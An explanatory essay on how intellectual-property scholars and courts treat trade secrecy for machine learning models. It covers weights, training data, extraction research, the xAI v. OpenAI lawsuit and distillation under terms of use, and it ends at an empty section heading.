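# How intellectual-property scholars assess trade secrecy for machine learning models

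## What is a trade secret, and which parts of a machine learning model can be one?

A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Examples include recipes, customer lists and manufacturing methods. Companies that sell access to machine learning models also rely on trade secret law. They typically run a model on their own servers, answer customers' queries over the internet, and don't disclose the code that built the model, the data used to train it or the numbers that training produced. If an employee or a rival takes any of these, the company can sue for the loss of a trade secret.

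Legal scholars disagree about how well this arrangement serves the public. Jeanne Fromer (2019), in *Machines as the New Oompa-Loompas*, argues that machine learning lets companies escape the limits on trade secrecy. Sonia Katyal (2019), in *The Paradox of Source Code Secrecy*, objects to secrecy around software that governments use to make decisions about people. Camilla Hrdy, in *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI*, is less worried about the doctrine itself and expects courts to handle generative models, which produce text or images on request, by analogy with older technologies.

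### The statutory test

American trade secret law began in nineteenth-century court decisions and was mostly state law until recently. Every state except New York has enacted some form of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act (UTSA), a model statute from 1979, amended in 1985. In 2016 Congress passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), which closely follows the UTSA and lets owners sue in federal court. The federal definition, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, covers nearly any kind of business or technical information, including "programs, or codes", in whatever form the owner stores it. To qualify, the information must meet three conditions.

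Competitors must not generally know the information or be able to ascertain it readily by proper means. What the wider public knows matters less. For example, the official comment to the UTSA, in the copy published by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), says that a metal-casting method is not secret if foundries know it, even if the public does not. Neither statute defines "readily ascertainable". The comment says the term covers anything available in trade journals or reference books. John Sprankling's *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* reports that most courts look at the time, effort and expense a defendant would need to get or reproduce the information.

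The information must also have economic value because it is secret. This requirement is easy to meet, and even knowledge of what fails can qualify. The UTSA comment mentions long and costly research proving that a process does not work, which would describe a developer's records of unsuccessful training runs.

Finally, the owner must make reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, such as telling employees that it is a trade secret, limiting access to those who need it, and controlling entry to the plant. Courts do not require extreme or unduly expensive precautions.

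Meeting the test gives the owner a claim only against misappropriation, which means acquiring, using or disclosing the secret by improper means or in breach of a duty of secrecy. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and espionage, and occasionally conduct that is otherwise lawful. In 1970, a federal appeals court held that photographing a rival's half-built chemical plant from an airplane was an improper way to learn its layout. Someone who receives a stolen secret is liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that it was stolen. Federal courts can order the defendant to stop, award damages and, for willful and malicious conduct, award additional damages of up to twice that amount.

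### Independent discovery, reverse engineering and employee skill

A trade secret can outlast a patent's twenty-year term because it lasts as long as the information stays secret, possibly forever. But it is a much weaker right, because rivals can lawfully gain the same knowledge through their own research (independent discovery) or by buying the product and working out how it was made (reverse engineering). The DTSA expressly excludes both from its definition of improper means.

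The courts added a limit for employees, who may take general knowledge and skill to their next job even if the old employer taught it to them. A judge in a case that Fromer cites said that any other rule would force departing workers to perform "a prefrontal lobotomy" on themselves. In *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race*, testimony to a House subcommittee, John Villasenor (2025) applied this limit to machine learning. An engineer who has spent five years developing algorithms for one company cannot take those algorithms to another, but may use the experience to design new ones there. In practice, it can be extremely hard to distinguish an employee's general skill from the employer's secrets.

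The Supreme Court has named two purposes for trade secret law, maintaining commercial ethics and encouraging invention. The law bans bribery and betrayal to serve the first purpose. According to Fromer, it serves the second because companies can expect to profit from what they develop, spend less on guarding it, and share it more safely with business partners. The law limits this protection because, if nobody could ever lawfully learn a secret, its owner could forbid useful applications indefinitely, including ones the owner had never thought of. Rivals who reverse engineer a product bring competition and often improve the product, but they usually have to spend a good deal of time and money first, so the original developer still gets a head start. Employees who change jobs spread know-how between firms, which some scholars credit for the success of Silicon Valley. Weaker trade secret protection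 also encourages inventors to seek patents, which put their inventions on public record.

Katyal doubts that the point about guarding costs applies to software, since hiding source code is cheap with or without legal protection. That seems right for code a small firm keeps on its own machines, but it is less convincing for the most valuable models. Villasenor describes American AI companies as ripe targets for theft and warns of state-sponsored hackers.

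### How developers make and sell a model

A model starts with an **architecture**, the design of a network of artificial neurons, which sets how many layers it has and how they connect. Engineers write **code** that builds this network and runs the training. They also assemble **training data**, which for an early version of ChatGPT came to 570 gigabytes of text from websites, books and other sources, according to Sprankling. During training, the network makes predictions about the data, perhaps more than a trillion times, and the software adjusts the network's internal numbers, called **weights**, in response to its errors. People then judge the model's answers, and the developer uses their judgments to adjust the weights further as part of fine-tuning. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture can run the finished model without paying to train it. Before offering the model to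 customers, the developer usually writes a **system prompt**, standing instructions that the model receives with each user's query. Customers of a closed model send queries and get outputs while the weights stay on the developer's servers, whereas anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

### Applying the test to a model's parts

Suppose a company trains a language model and keeps the weights on its own servers, where only a few engineers can access them. The weights should qualify as a trade secret. Competitors do not know them and would need at least an expensive training run to reproduce them. The weights are valuable because a rival who had them would avoid that expense. Restricted access, passwords and confidentiality agreements are the sort of precautions that courts accept.

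A company cannot explain what most of the numbers in its model's weights do, which is odd for a trade secret. Villasenor concluded that a company can own a secret it does not understand, because the statutes require that outsiders not know the secret and do not mention the owner's knowledge. In his example, an AI system develops an algorithm for itself, and an employee leaves with a printed description before any human has read it. Denying the company a claim would be absurd. To win a lawsuit, the company would still have to describe the algorithm in some detail, which could be difficult. This should be easier for weights, since the company can produce the file.

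Hrdy says that model weights can "potentially" be trade secrets. In *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), a post on the intellectual property blog Written Description, she reasons that AI companies evidently regard weights as secrets because releasing them is a large part of what it means to market a model as open source. This is evidence of what the industry believes, and she cites no court ruling on the point. Her caution is reasonable, since no office registers trade secrets and an owner has to prove each condition when a dispute arises. But nothing in the statutory definition appears to rule weights out. According to a notice from Rutgers, where she teaches, Hrdy thinks that many of the rules courts developed for ordinary software apply straightforwardly to generative AI.

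If a company posts a model's weights for anyone to download, the weights don't qualify as a trade secret, because competitors can get them in minutes and the company has made no effort to keep them secret. Courts can be strict about far smaller disclosures. In *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, a federal court dismissed a user's claims under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) because she had voluntarily disclosed her allegedly secret frameworks to OpenAI while using ChatGPT to create them, according to IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026). Developers of "open" models often publish the weights but withhold their data, source code and training methods, which can remain trade secrets.

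If someone steals a company's weights and posts them online, the company can recover damages from the thief for misappropriation, which it couldn't do if it had released the weights itself. But it may still lose the secret. Under the UTSA, a defendant can ask the court to lift an injunction once the information is no longer secret, although the court may keep it in force a little longer to cancel the defendant's unfair head start.

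A training dataset drawn partly from public websites can also be a trade secret, though the case is less clear-cut. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California, says that a compilation can be a trade secret even if every item in it is generally known, provided that someone has combined the items "in a novel way". The company therefore protects its choice of sources, what it filtered out and the proportions in which it mixed the rest. Anyone can still collect the underlying web pages, and a company that had merely copied a well-known public collection would have little to claim.

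Sprankling points out that courts have so far judged what is "readily ascertainable" by human abilities, so information can still be a trade secret if a person would need great effort to piece it together from scattered public clues. He expects courts to move to a standard based on what AI can find. Under that standard, some compilations would lose protection, and some computer code might too, because AI systems can also write code.

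An architecture that a company has described in a research paper does not qualify as a trade secret, because reading published literature is a proper means of learning about it. Design choices and abandoned variants left out of the paper can still qualify.

Code that never leaves the company qualifies as a trade secret for much the same reasons as unreleased weights. System prompts are more doubtful. Hrdy (2025), in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, questioned whether they meet any of the three conditions once the public can use the model.

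### Why developers prefer secrecy to patents and copyright

Software companies have not always depended on secrecy to this extent, and Katyal traces how that changed. In the early decades, sellers bundled programs with hardware or wrote them for individual clients, and contracts and secrecy were enough protection. A mass market then made copyright attractive, but registration meant depositing the full source code with the Copyright Office. Few companies were willing to do that, and the Office registered only about 1,200 programs between 1966 and 1978. In 1989 it adopted rules that let applicants submit just the first and last twenty-five pages of code with the secret passages blocked out, so a developer could have both a copyright and a trade secret in the same program.

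Patents came next. The Supreme Court allowed a patent on a computer-assisted process for curing rubber in 1981, and a 1998 appeals court decision opened the way to patents on software-based business methods. Annual applications for such patents rose from 1,320 in 1998 to more than 10,000 in 2008. Courts later became stricter, and in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014) the Supreme Court struck down patents on a computerized method of managing financial risk. Under *Alice*, a court first asks whether the patent claims an abstract idea and, if it does, whether the claim adds "significantly more" than that idea. Some software can still be patented, for instance if it improves how the computer works, but developers have trouble predicting which. Katyal concludes that this uncertainty has made secrecy the safe default, and calls the current period a fourth phase.

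Source code stayed hidden throughout, because patent applicants did not have to reveal it either. Fromer nonetheless reports that software companies were long reluctant to rely on trade secrecy. Companies sold programs as object code, the ones and zeroes that a computer executes, and could not count on the source code staying secret because skilled programmers could work back from the object code to an approximation of it.

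The Supreme Court's main defense of trade secrecy is *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974), a case about synthetic crystals. The Court held that federal patent law does not preempt state trade secret law, even though patent law aims at public disclosure. It reasoned that abolishing trade secrecy would bring little extra disclosure of inventions that nobody could patent. It expected owners of clearly patentable inventions to choose patents, because trade secret law "functions relatively as a sieve" and doesn't stop others from discovering an invention independently or reverse engineering it. Where patentability was doubtful, the Court thought any gain in disclosure too speculative to justify the harm of abolishing trade secrecy.

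Katyal, drawing on the legal scholar Sharon Sandeen, argues that these assumptions hold less well today. Software inventors can no longer tell in advance whether they will get a patent. In 1974 the Patent Office kept unsuccessful applications confidential, but it now publishes applications after eighteen months, whether or not it grants a patent. Hidden source code is also harder for outsiders to work out than the crystals in *Kewanee* were, so secrecy protects it better. Her argument weakens the Court's assumption that people with patentable inventions will patent them, but it does not show that *Kewanee* was wrong about preemption.

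In Written Description, Hrdy likewise advises AI companies that the usual considerations favor secrecy for at least some algorithms, code, training data, architectures, weights and fine-tuning information, mainly because these are so easy to keep secret. Trade secret protection may also outlast a patent, and the company avoids having a patent application published after eighteen months. Patents are hard to enforce when outsiders cannot readily work out an algorithm from a product, because the patent owner will struggle to detect that a rival's product uses it.

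Trade secret law also doesn't require a human creator. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that only a natural person can be an inventor under the Patent Act, and the Copyright Office requires human authorship. For this reason, Campanelli (2024), in *Can ChatGPT Keep a Secret?*, judged trade secrecy the most viable protection for AI-generated inventions, but warned that the lack of disclosure holds back scientific progress. The absence of a human-creator requirement could also matter for the model itself, because an automated process produces its weights.

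Sprankling sees a deeper difficulty in protecting AI-generated information, because trade secret law assumes that people create valuable information and need a legal incentive to do so, and an AI system needs no such incentive. He still favors protection, because the people who build these systems, run them and bring the results to market do respond to incentives. I think his other, practical argument is stronger. If the law protected only human-made secrets, owners could lie about where theirs came from, since there is no registry of trade secrets and no reliable way to tell who or what produced a piece of information.

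## Does machine learning remove the limits on trade secrecy?

Rivals can lawfully gain the knowledge behind a trade secret by discovering it themselves, reverse engineering a product, or hiring people who have learned the trade. Fromer argued in 2019 that changes in computing were closing off all three routes. She compares modern computers to the Oompa-Loompas in Roald Dahl's *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, who replace the workers Willy Wonka fires because rivals have planted spies among them. The Oompa-Loompas live inside the factory, and no spy could impersonate them. Computers similarly hold a company's valuable know-how and can't be hired away by another company.

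### Three trends and the limits they weaken

Software companies that wanted secrecy used to depend on contracts, such as license terms that banned reverse engineering of the object code they sold. But customers can break contracts, and not every company used them. According to Fromer, companies now have a technical barrier that is much harder to get around.

The first trend, cloud computing, mainly weakens reverse engineering. When a program runs on the provider's servers, customers see the interface, their inputs and the outputs. They never receive the object code, so they can't take it apart.

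Reliance on data and machine learning weakens independent discovery as well. A company gets its data by attracting millions of users or by paying other companies large sums, and few rivals can do either. Fromer also thought nobody could reverse engineer the data, because the finished software does not contain it and a model is too complex to convert back into even a rough approximation of the training data. The company can keep the model itself on its own servers. In a footnote, however, she acknowledged that researchers had copied certain models by sending them queries online. This worked on models that accepted incomplete inputs and reported a confidence level for each prediction, and she thought countermeasures might reduce the risk.

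Automation weakens the limit that keeps employees' general knowledge and skill outside trade secrecy. Workers who quit take that skill to their next employer, but a machine that does the same job stays with the company. Fromer described this trend as in its early stages and cited a McKinsey forecast that up to a third of the American labor force could lose their jobs to automation by 2030. The people who build the machines gain skills they can take elsewhere, but she expected them to be fewer than the workers replaced. And when a machine learns a task from data, its builders may never acquire what those workers knew.

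In *Fromer* (2019), a review of the article on the blog Written Description, Hrdy called the discussion of automation a key passage. She took its message to be that we should be "a little worried", which is milder than Fromer's conclusion that protection has become excessive.

### Why perpetual secrecy would be harmful

The law can tolerate trade secrets that never expire because most of them eventually get out. With all three routes closed, protection lasts as long as the owner wants. Fromer expects that the owner will charge high prices or restrict access, and that rivals will have nothing to build on. The owner would also have little reason to seek a patent and disclose its invention. The reward would be larger than necessary, since many companies would have developed the same technology for a shorter head start.

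Fromer supports this with history. One study she cites found that at the start of the twentieth century, the first company to market a new product had an average of 33 years before competitors entered. In the second half of the century, the average was only 3.4 years. The study attributes the drop partly to knowledge and skills moving more freely between firms. The software industry also innovated quickly in the decades when trade secrecy was of little use to it. Neither fact isolates the effect of secrecy, since software companies in those decades also had patents and copyright. Fromer says only that innovation "might" slow and that fewer competitors might enter.

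### Possible remedies and their costs

Fromer warns that abolishing trade secret protection for this kind of information, the most obvious remedy, would not make it public. A company that could no longer sue over misappropriation could still keep the information on locked servers.

Fromer sees three possible results of abolishing trade secrecy protection. Some companies might never develop the technology, because they could no longer sue anyone who stole it. Others might turn to patents, which would probably leave society better off. The rest might continue to innovate in secret for a head start and spend more on security than they do now, which would make their secrets even harder to discover and divert money from research. Fromer sees one possible benefit in this extra spending, since it would leave a dominant company with less money to extend its lead. She would consider abolition if we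 could be confident that companies would choose patents or that their security spending would have this benefit, or if the lost innovation would matter less than the gains.

Compelled disclosure would release code, data and models. But a government cannot demand a secret that it doesn't know about, and disclosure could destroy the incentive to innovate. Releasing training data might also violate the privacy of the people in it. Compulsory licensing, under which a company must share its secret with competitors in return for payment, would preserve some of the reward. The government would still have to know that the secret exists, and it would have to set a price that balances the developer's incentive against competitors' access.

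Courts could instead treat more ways of getting a secret as proper, perhaps even some forms of hacking. Fromer doubts that anyone could define these methods without permitting the trespasses and betrayals that the law exists to prevent. Courts could also demand stricter security before they recognize a trade secret, but companies would again spend money on security that might have gone to innovation. A stricter test seems particularly ill-suited to cloud companies, which already guard their models closely and would probably pass it.

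Another option is to leave trade secret law alone and treat anticompetitive misuse of secrecy as an antitrust violation. Fromer raises no specific objection to this, but she doesn't say what conduct would count as misuse. She also suggests revising patent or copyright law to make that protection more attractive to developers.

Fromer thinks any reform should be narrow, partly because the market might correct itself. The computing industry had moved away from secrecy once before, when it began to sell software separately from hardware. In 2019, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had recently begun offering access to their AI tools through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other companies' programs send requests to a model. If every competitor in an industry can use the same tools, secrecy hinders them less. But Fromer notes that competing with the providers themselves remains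 difficult because they keep their data and software secret.

### Can outsiders recover the training data?

Fromer's claim that a finished model does not contain its training data is wrong for at least some of the data. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. At short intervals through each book, they gave the model 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1 percent. As a check, they ran the same test on books published after the models were trained, and found nothing close to that threshold except boilerplate and popular quotations.

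By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 96 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. From only the first few words, the researchers got it to generate a nearly exact copy of the whole book. This was an extreme case. Most of the models had memorized little of most books, and even Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 percent of passages sampled at random from Books3.

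That method requires access to a model's weights, but Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, got similar results from closed models. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then tested them on 81 books, by 47 authors, that they had not used in the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced about 7 percent of a book on average, and never more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, the models reproduced as much as 85 to 90 percent of some books, with unbroken passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on one novelist's work led the models to reproduce books by unrelated authors, whereas fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect. This suggests that the text was already in the weights.

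The highest percentages are less dramatic than they sound, because they combine a hundred attempts at each excerpt and count matches as short as five words. When the researchers fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, only about 6 percent of the matched text came from passages of 50 words or more.

A developer's trade secret is how it chose, filtered and mixed its sources, not the text of a novel that anyone can buy. Extracted text does give some clues about the sources. Liu and colleagues found that 90 percent of the extracted passages longer than 150 words were missing from two large collections of web text, while 80 of the 81 books appear in Books3 or LibGen, another pirate library. They infer that the developers probably trained on complete books. A rival could learn this much only by first guessing which texts to test for, and it would still not know how the developer filtered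 the sources or in what proportions it mixed them.

Developers also compete through smaller datasets that teach a model to follow instructions, reason or solve math problems. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo 2, whose training data is public, so they could compare its outputs with the originals. They generated a million samples and searched for the training example closest in meaning to each. Many samples were near copies, such as the same math question with different wrong answer choices. A search for matching text would have missed at least nine-tenths of what they found. When they trained another model on data extracted this way, it recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance.

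Their technique does not work directly on closed models, because it needs control over how prompts are formatted. But they point out that a company that trains its own model on a rival's outputs (distillation) may be training partly on the rival's original data. If so, the exception Fromer makes in a footnote for models that can be copied through queries also covers some of the data, whether or not the copying is lawful.

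An outsider can also use a model's weights to help find a substitute for its training data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and selected public web texts that would push the weights in the same direction. On a news classification test, a model trained on the selected texts reached 80 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for randomly chosen texts and 88 percent for the real data. On two other classification tests, the method closed less than half of the gap between random and real data. The method requires both sets of weights, so it cannot be used on a closed model.

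Fromer was mistaken about what models contain. But none of these studies reconstructed a closed model's dataset, so she still seems to be right that a rival cannot recover all the training data from such a model.

Memorization does create a risk for other companies' secrets. Sarah Tishler, a trade secret lawyer, warns that a model might reproduce confidential documents from its training data (Tishler (2026), in *Verbatim Recall In LLMs*). A business that lets staff use AI tools because the vendor says its models don't store data might then struggle to show that it took reasonable precautions. Cooper and colleagues found that the most heavily memorized books were often popular ones, probably because other sources repeat their text. A confidential memo may appear in the data only once, so it may be less likely to be memorized than a popular novel, though Tishler sees no reason why business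 information would behave differently from novels.

### Can rivals make the same discoveries?

Several companies have built capable language models and published the weights. This is hard to reconcile with Fromer's expectation that few rivals could make such discoveries independently. The models that Cooper and colleagues tested came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and DeepSeek, among others. In March 2025, Meta announced that its Llama models had been downloaded more than one billion times. Liu and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3.1 as state of the art, alongside closed models from OpenAI and Google.

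They also found that all three models had memorized the same books in the same places, and that the amount they reproduced of each book correlated at 0.90 or higher. The most likely explanation is that the developers trained on much of the same material. So rivals can assemble overlapping data without seeing each other's, although these developers may have used the same pirate libraries.

A rival doesn't need to find the same weights to compete. It can train a comparable model through its own work and sell it freely while the first company's weights remain secret. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also modify it and build products on it. Fromer feared losing this competition and follow-on innovation, but both have come about without any change to trade secret law.

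Her point about resources still partly holds. Meta, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba are among the largest companies in the world, and a small newcomer could not easily repeat their work from scratch. But there are exceptions. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, developed OLMo 2 and published all of its training data, including 22.4 terabytes for the initial stage. DeepSeek was less open. It published its reasoning model R1 and the base model it came from, but, as Morris and colleagues note, outsiders have had to speculate about the data used to turn the base model into R1.

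Companies can also stop publishing weights, and copyright law may give them a reason to. If a court decided that a model is an infringing copy of the books it has memorized, every download could count as a further infringement. Cooper and colleagues point out that damages can reach $150,000 for each work, and that such a rule would treat open-weight models more harshly than closed ones. They see no good policy reason for that difference. The rule would also encourage the kind of secrecy that worries Fromer.

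### Does knowledge still move with employees?

In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives allegedly left Elon Musk's company xAI for OpenAI. xAI sued OpenAI that September, claiming that OpenAI had encouraged them to bring trade secrets. Two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had allegedly taken source code and other confidential material. The evidence against others was weaker. One had tried and failed to open an internal xAI document after starting at OpenAI, according to Courthouse News, and two were not accused of taking anything.

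Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on February 24, 2026, but allowed xAI to revise its complaint. xAI had pointed out that several of the employees dealt with the same recruiter over an encrypted messaging app and downloaded files while negotiating their job offers. According to the Daily Journal, the judge wrote that "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself". She thought xAI might have claims against a couple of the employees, but OpenAI was the only defendant.

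The result depended partly on California law. Many other jurisdictions accept an argument called inevitable disclosure, which holds that someone who takes a similar job at a competitor is bound to use the old employer's secrets. *XAI V. OpenAI* (Tishler, 2026) explains that California rejects this argument because it would in effect ban people from working for competitors. The owner of a secret there has to show that the new employer actually acquired, used or disclosed it. xAI's early success against Li made this harder to show. xAI won a temporary order that kept him from working at OpenAI until he had deleted xAI's files, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer, so there was little basis for saying that OpenAI had used anything he took.

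xAI tried again with allegations that OpenAI had encouraged a new hire to discuss his previous work. On June 15 the judge dismissed the case for good, and said that further changes to the complaint would be "futile", according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). She regarded questions about past projects as a routine part of hiring. If they were enough for a lawsuit, employers could face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", in a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). At most, xAI had described OpenAI passively receiving information, which is not misappropriation under the DTSA, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, reports. In July xAI gave notice that it would appeal.

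Lin ruled on xAI's allegations without weighing any evidence. Her decisions suggest that an AI company in California can hire a rival's engineers, ask about their experience and benefit from their general skill, even when some of them are suspected of theft. The decisions don't excuse employees who steal files.

The case only partly tests Fromer's argument about automation. She was mainly concerned with machines that replace cashiers, factory workers and customer service staff, and a competitor can't get the knowledge stored in those machines by hiring an AI engineer. But the engineers know how their company trains its models and which experiments failed, and a few of them can take much of that knowledge to a competitor. If AI systems also took over most of the engineering, competitors would learn less by hiring a company's staff, as she predicted.

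Closed models also make trade secrets harder to enforce, which Fromer did not consider. When a company runs its model on its own servers, rivals can't see its secrets, but they also can't see whether it has stolen theirs. Tishler notes that an outsider can rarely tell whether a competitor's model uses a stolen file, and that courts have so far refused to relax their requirements for plaintiffs who can't see inside the defendant's systems.

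Fromer's argument about reverse engineering is the strongest. A developer that never releases its weights or code may be able to keep them secret indefinitely, and abolishing trade secret protection would not change this. But a secret model is worth much less once competitors offer something comparable, so a developer can lose its advantage even if its model stays secret. While rivals continue to publish strong models, the competition argument for forcing developers to disclose or license theirs is weak. It would become stronger if the large developers stopped releasing weights.

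## Can a company sell access to a model and still keep it secret?

Cloud delivery still largely protects a closed model's weights from reverse engineering, as Fromer expected, because customers never receive the program. But customers do receive the model's answers, and a rival who collects enough of them can train a similar model. Camilla Hrdy's *Keeping ChatGPT a Trade Secret While Selling It Too* (2025), in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, examines how developers combine trade secret and contract law to prevent this while selling their models to the public.

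At first, few people took the threat of reverse engineering seriously. When Hrdy asked a panel at a 2023 trade secret conference whether anyone could reverse engineer ChatGPT, several panelists laughed. One of her students, Devin Owens, insisted that a rival could mimic a model by sending it a massive number of queries and training on the responses. Early in 2025, OpenAI alleged that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used ChatGPT's outputs to develop a competing model.

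### Secrecy after a sale

A company can sell a product to millions of people and still have trade secrets in it. Courts have let software companies claim their source code as a secret even after distributing the object code widely, because it is difficult to recover the source code from the object code. Hrdy expects courts to apply these precedents to generative AI. A closed model is in one way an easier case, since its customers don't even get the object code. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, concludes that the weights and training methods of leading models "comfortably satisfy" the statutory test.

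These precedents don't protect what any customer can see. Some courts have held that a software company forfeits secrecy in plainly visible features if it releases them without a confidentiality provision, as Hrdy notes in Written Description. Cases are harder when a user can extract information that the model doesn't normally display. Hrdy thinks the developer has arguably not taken reasonable precautions if simple prompting extracts the information quickly and cheaply. But courts give great deference to passwords, other security measures and contracts.

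### What terms of use add

Most developers of closed models forbid customers to use the outputs to build competing models. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) collects examples from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others. Google's terms for its Gemini models also prohibit attempts to reverse engineer or extract the underlying data or weights. Some open-weight models come with similar restrictions, although Meta dropped its ban on using Llama outputs to improve other language models when it released Llama 3.1.

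A developer can point to these terms as evidence of reasonable precautions. It may also argue that a customer who breaks them has acquired its secrets by improper means. If a court agrees, the customer has committed misappropriation as well as a breach of contract, and faces much more serious consequences.

Suppose a customer breaks the terms of service by collecting a million answers and selling them to a rival developer that has never used the service. The rival never agreed to those terms, so the developer can't sue it for breach of contract. But if the answers contain a trade secret, and the rival knew or had reason to know that the customer got it by improper means, the rival is liable for misappropriation. The developer could then ask a court to stop the rival from using the secret and, if the misappropriation was willful and malicious, to award extra damages.

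A developer could reach this result by showing that the customer broke a duty of confidence. Hrdy doubts that mass-market terms create such a duty, even when they describe the software as confidential. Customers accept these terms without negotiation, and she thinks courts are unlikely to treat every user of a public service as someone entrusted with a secret. Her view seems right. A promise not to reverse engineer a product is also different from a promise not to disclose what one learns from it.

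The developer would therefore have to rely on some other improper means, and the cases conflict on this point. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a case before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, the defendant had used a bot to scrape insurance quotes from a website. Hrdy reads the decision as suggesting that scraping with a bot might be improper in itself. Israel Desks' *December Edition 2025* (2025) describes a scraping case, apparently the same one, in which the court recognized that using a bot to collect an otherwise infeasible amount of data could be improper. On this reasoning, a rival could be liable for collecting data on that scale even if no contract forbade it.

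Other courts have focused on the contract. According to Hrdy, some have held that a person who gets information by knowingly violating terms of use has by definition used improper means. But in *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal district court in California held that breaching the terms does not make reverse engineering an improper means, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) points out.

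### Hrdy's preemption argument

Hrdy's solution relies on the DTSA, which does not treat reverse engineering as improper means. Someone who lawfully obtains a product and works out its secrets has therefore not misappropriated them under federal law. States have their own trade secret laws, but under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause they can't enforce a rule that conflicts with federal law. Federal law would therefore preempt a state rule that turned lawful reverse engineering into misappropriation because of a boilerplate clause. According to a summary by the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy & Law, Hrdy concludes that reverse engineering a publicly distributed generative model is not misappropriation, even if the terms of use prohibit reverse engineering or competition.

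The argument that the DTSA preempts state law can be challenged. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1838, the federal statute generally does not displace state remedies for trade secret misappropriation. A state could argue that Congress meant to let states keep their own rules, including stricter ones. A possible reply is that the section preserves remedies for misappropriation but does not let states redefine "misappropriation" to include conduct that Congress treated as lawful.

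If a developer sues under the DTSA, there is no state rule to preempt. The court only has to decide whether the defendant's conduct counts as reverse engineering under the federal definition. Hrdy's position seems stronger here, because the definition contains no exception for products sold with restrictive terms.

The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Kewanee* also supports her argument. The Court let state trade secret law coexist with patent law partly because trade secret law allows anyone to reverse engineer. If a seller could prevent that by attaching standard terms to every copy, a trade secret would become much more like a patent that never expires. Henderson and Lemley similarly argue that a ruling that let boilerplate contracts prevent lawful reverse engineering would probably run into preemption problems.

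### Are the terms enforceable as contracts?

Under Hrdy's rule, a developer might still sue its customers for breach of contract, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that this would achieve much. They first ask whether the customer agreed to anything. Courts generally enforce terms that a user must click to accept. They are less consistent about sign-in pages that only say use is subject to the terms, and the Ninth Circuit does not enforce terms that are merely posted on a site. Developers can easily meet these requirements, and many do, but in October 2024 people could still use a version of ChatGPT without logging in. In a 2024 case about Facebook and Instagram, a court rejected Meta's contract claim against the data company Bright Data, which could collect public information without using an account.

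Even a valid contract may conflict with federal copyright law. Developers probably don't own a copyright in their models' outputs, and several disclaim ownership or assign any rights to the user. A ban on training with those outputs therefore gives a developer control over text that it doesn't own. Courts disagree about whether a contract can do this. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that copyright law does not preempt an ordinary contract between two parties, because the contract binds only those who agree to it. The Second Circuit took a different view in 2022, after the lyrics website Genius sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that it was using its contract claim to try to enforce rights equivalent to copyright.

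Henderson and Lemley consider the Genius case almost identical to distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The comparison is useful but inexact, because Google displayed the copied text in its search results, whereas a rival developer trains on the outputs and may never publish them. A court could decide that a ban on training restricts something other than copying.

A California case gives them broader support. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the social media company X sued Bright Data for scraping and selling public posts that belonged to X's users. Judge William Alsup held that copyright law preempted the claims because X was using mass-market terms to create a private copyright system. He also objected that the terms would prevent scrapers from relying on fair use, the rule that permits some unlicensed copying. AI developers themselves rely on fair use to defend training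 on other people's books and websites, so they would be in an awkward position if they asked a court to stop rivals from training on outputs that the developers don't own.

Courts also disagree on whether to enforce contracts that specifically prohibit reverse engineering. In *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), the Fifth Circuit held that federal law preempted a state law enforcing a ban on decompiling software. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit held, over a dissent, that federal law did not preempt a contractual ban on reverse engineering. Bans on building competing products may violate antitrust law or, in California, the state's rule against noncompete agreements.

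Winning a lawsuit might not help a developer much. Damages would be hard to calculate, and anyone who got the outputs from a customer would be free to train on them. A victory could also backfire, because websites increasingly add "do not train" clauses to their own terms and could use the ruling against AI companies. Henderson and Lemley found that developers had suspended some accounts for breaking their terms but had not sought damages or injunctions. A developer can close an account without suing, but that doesn't recover the outputs the customer has already collected.

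### Is distillation misappropriation?

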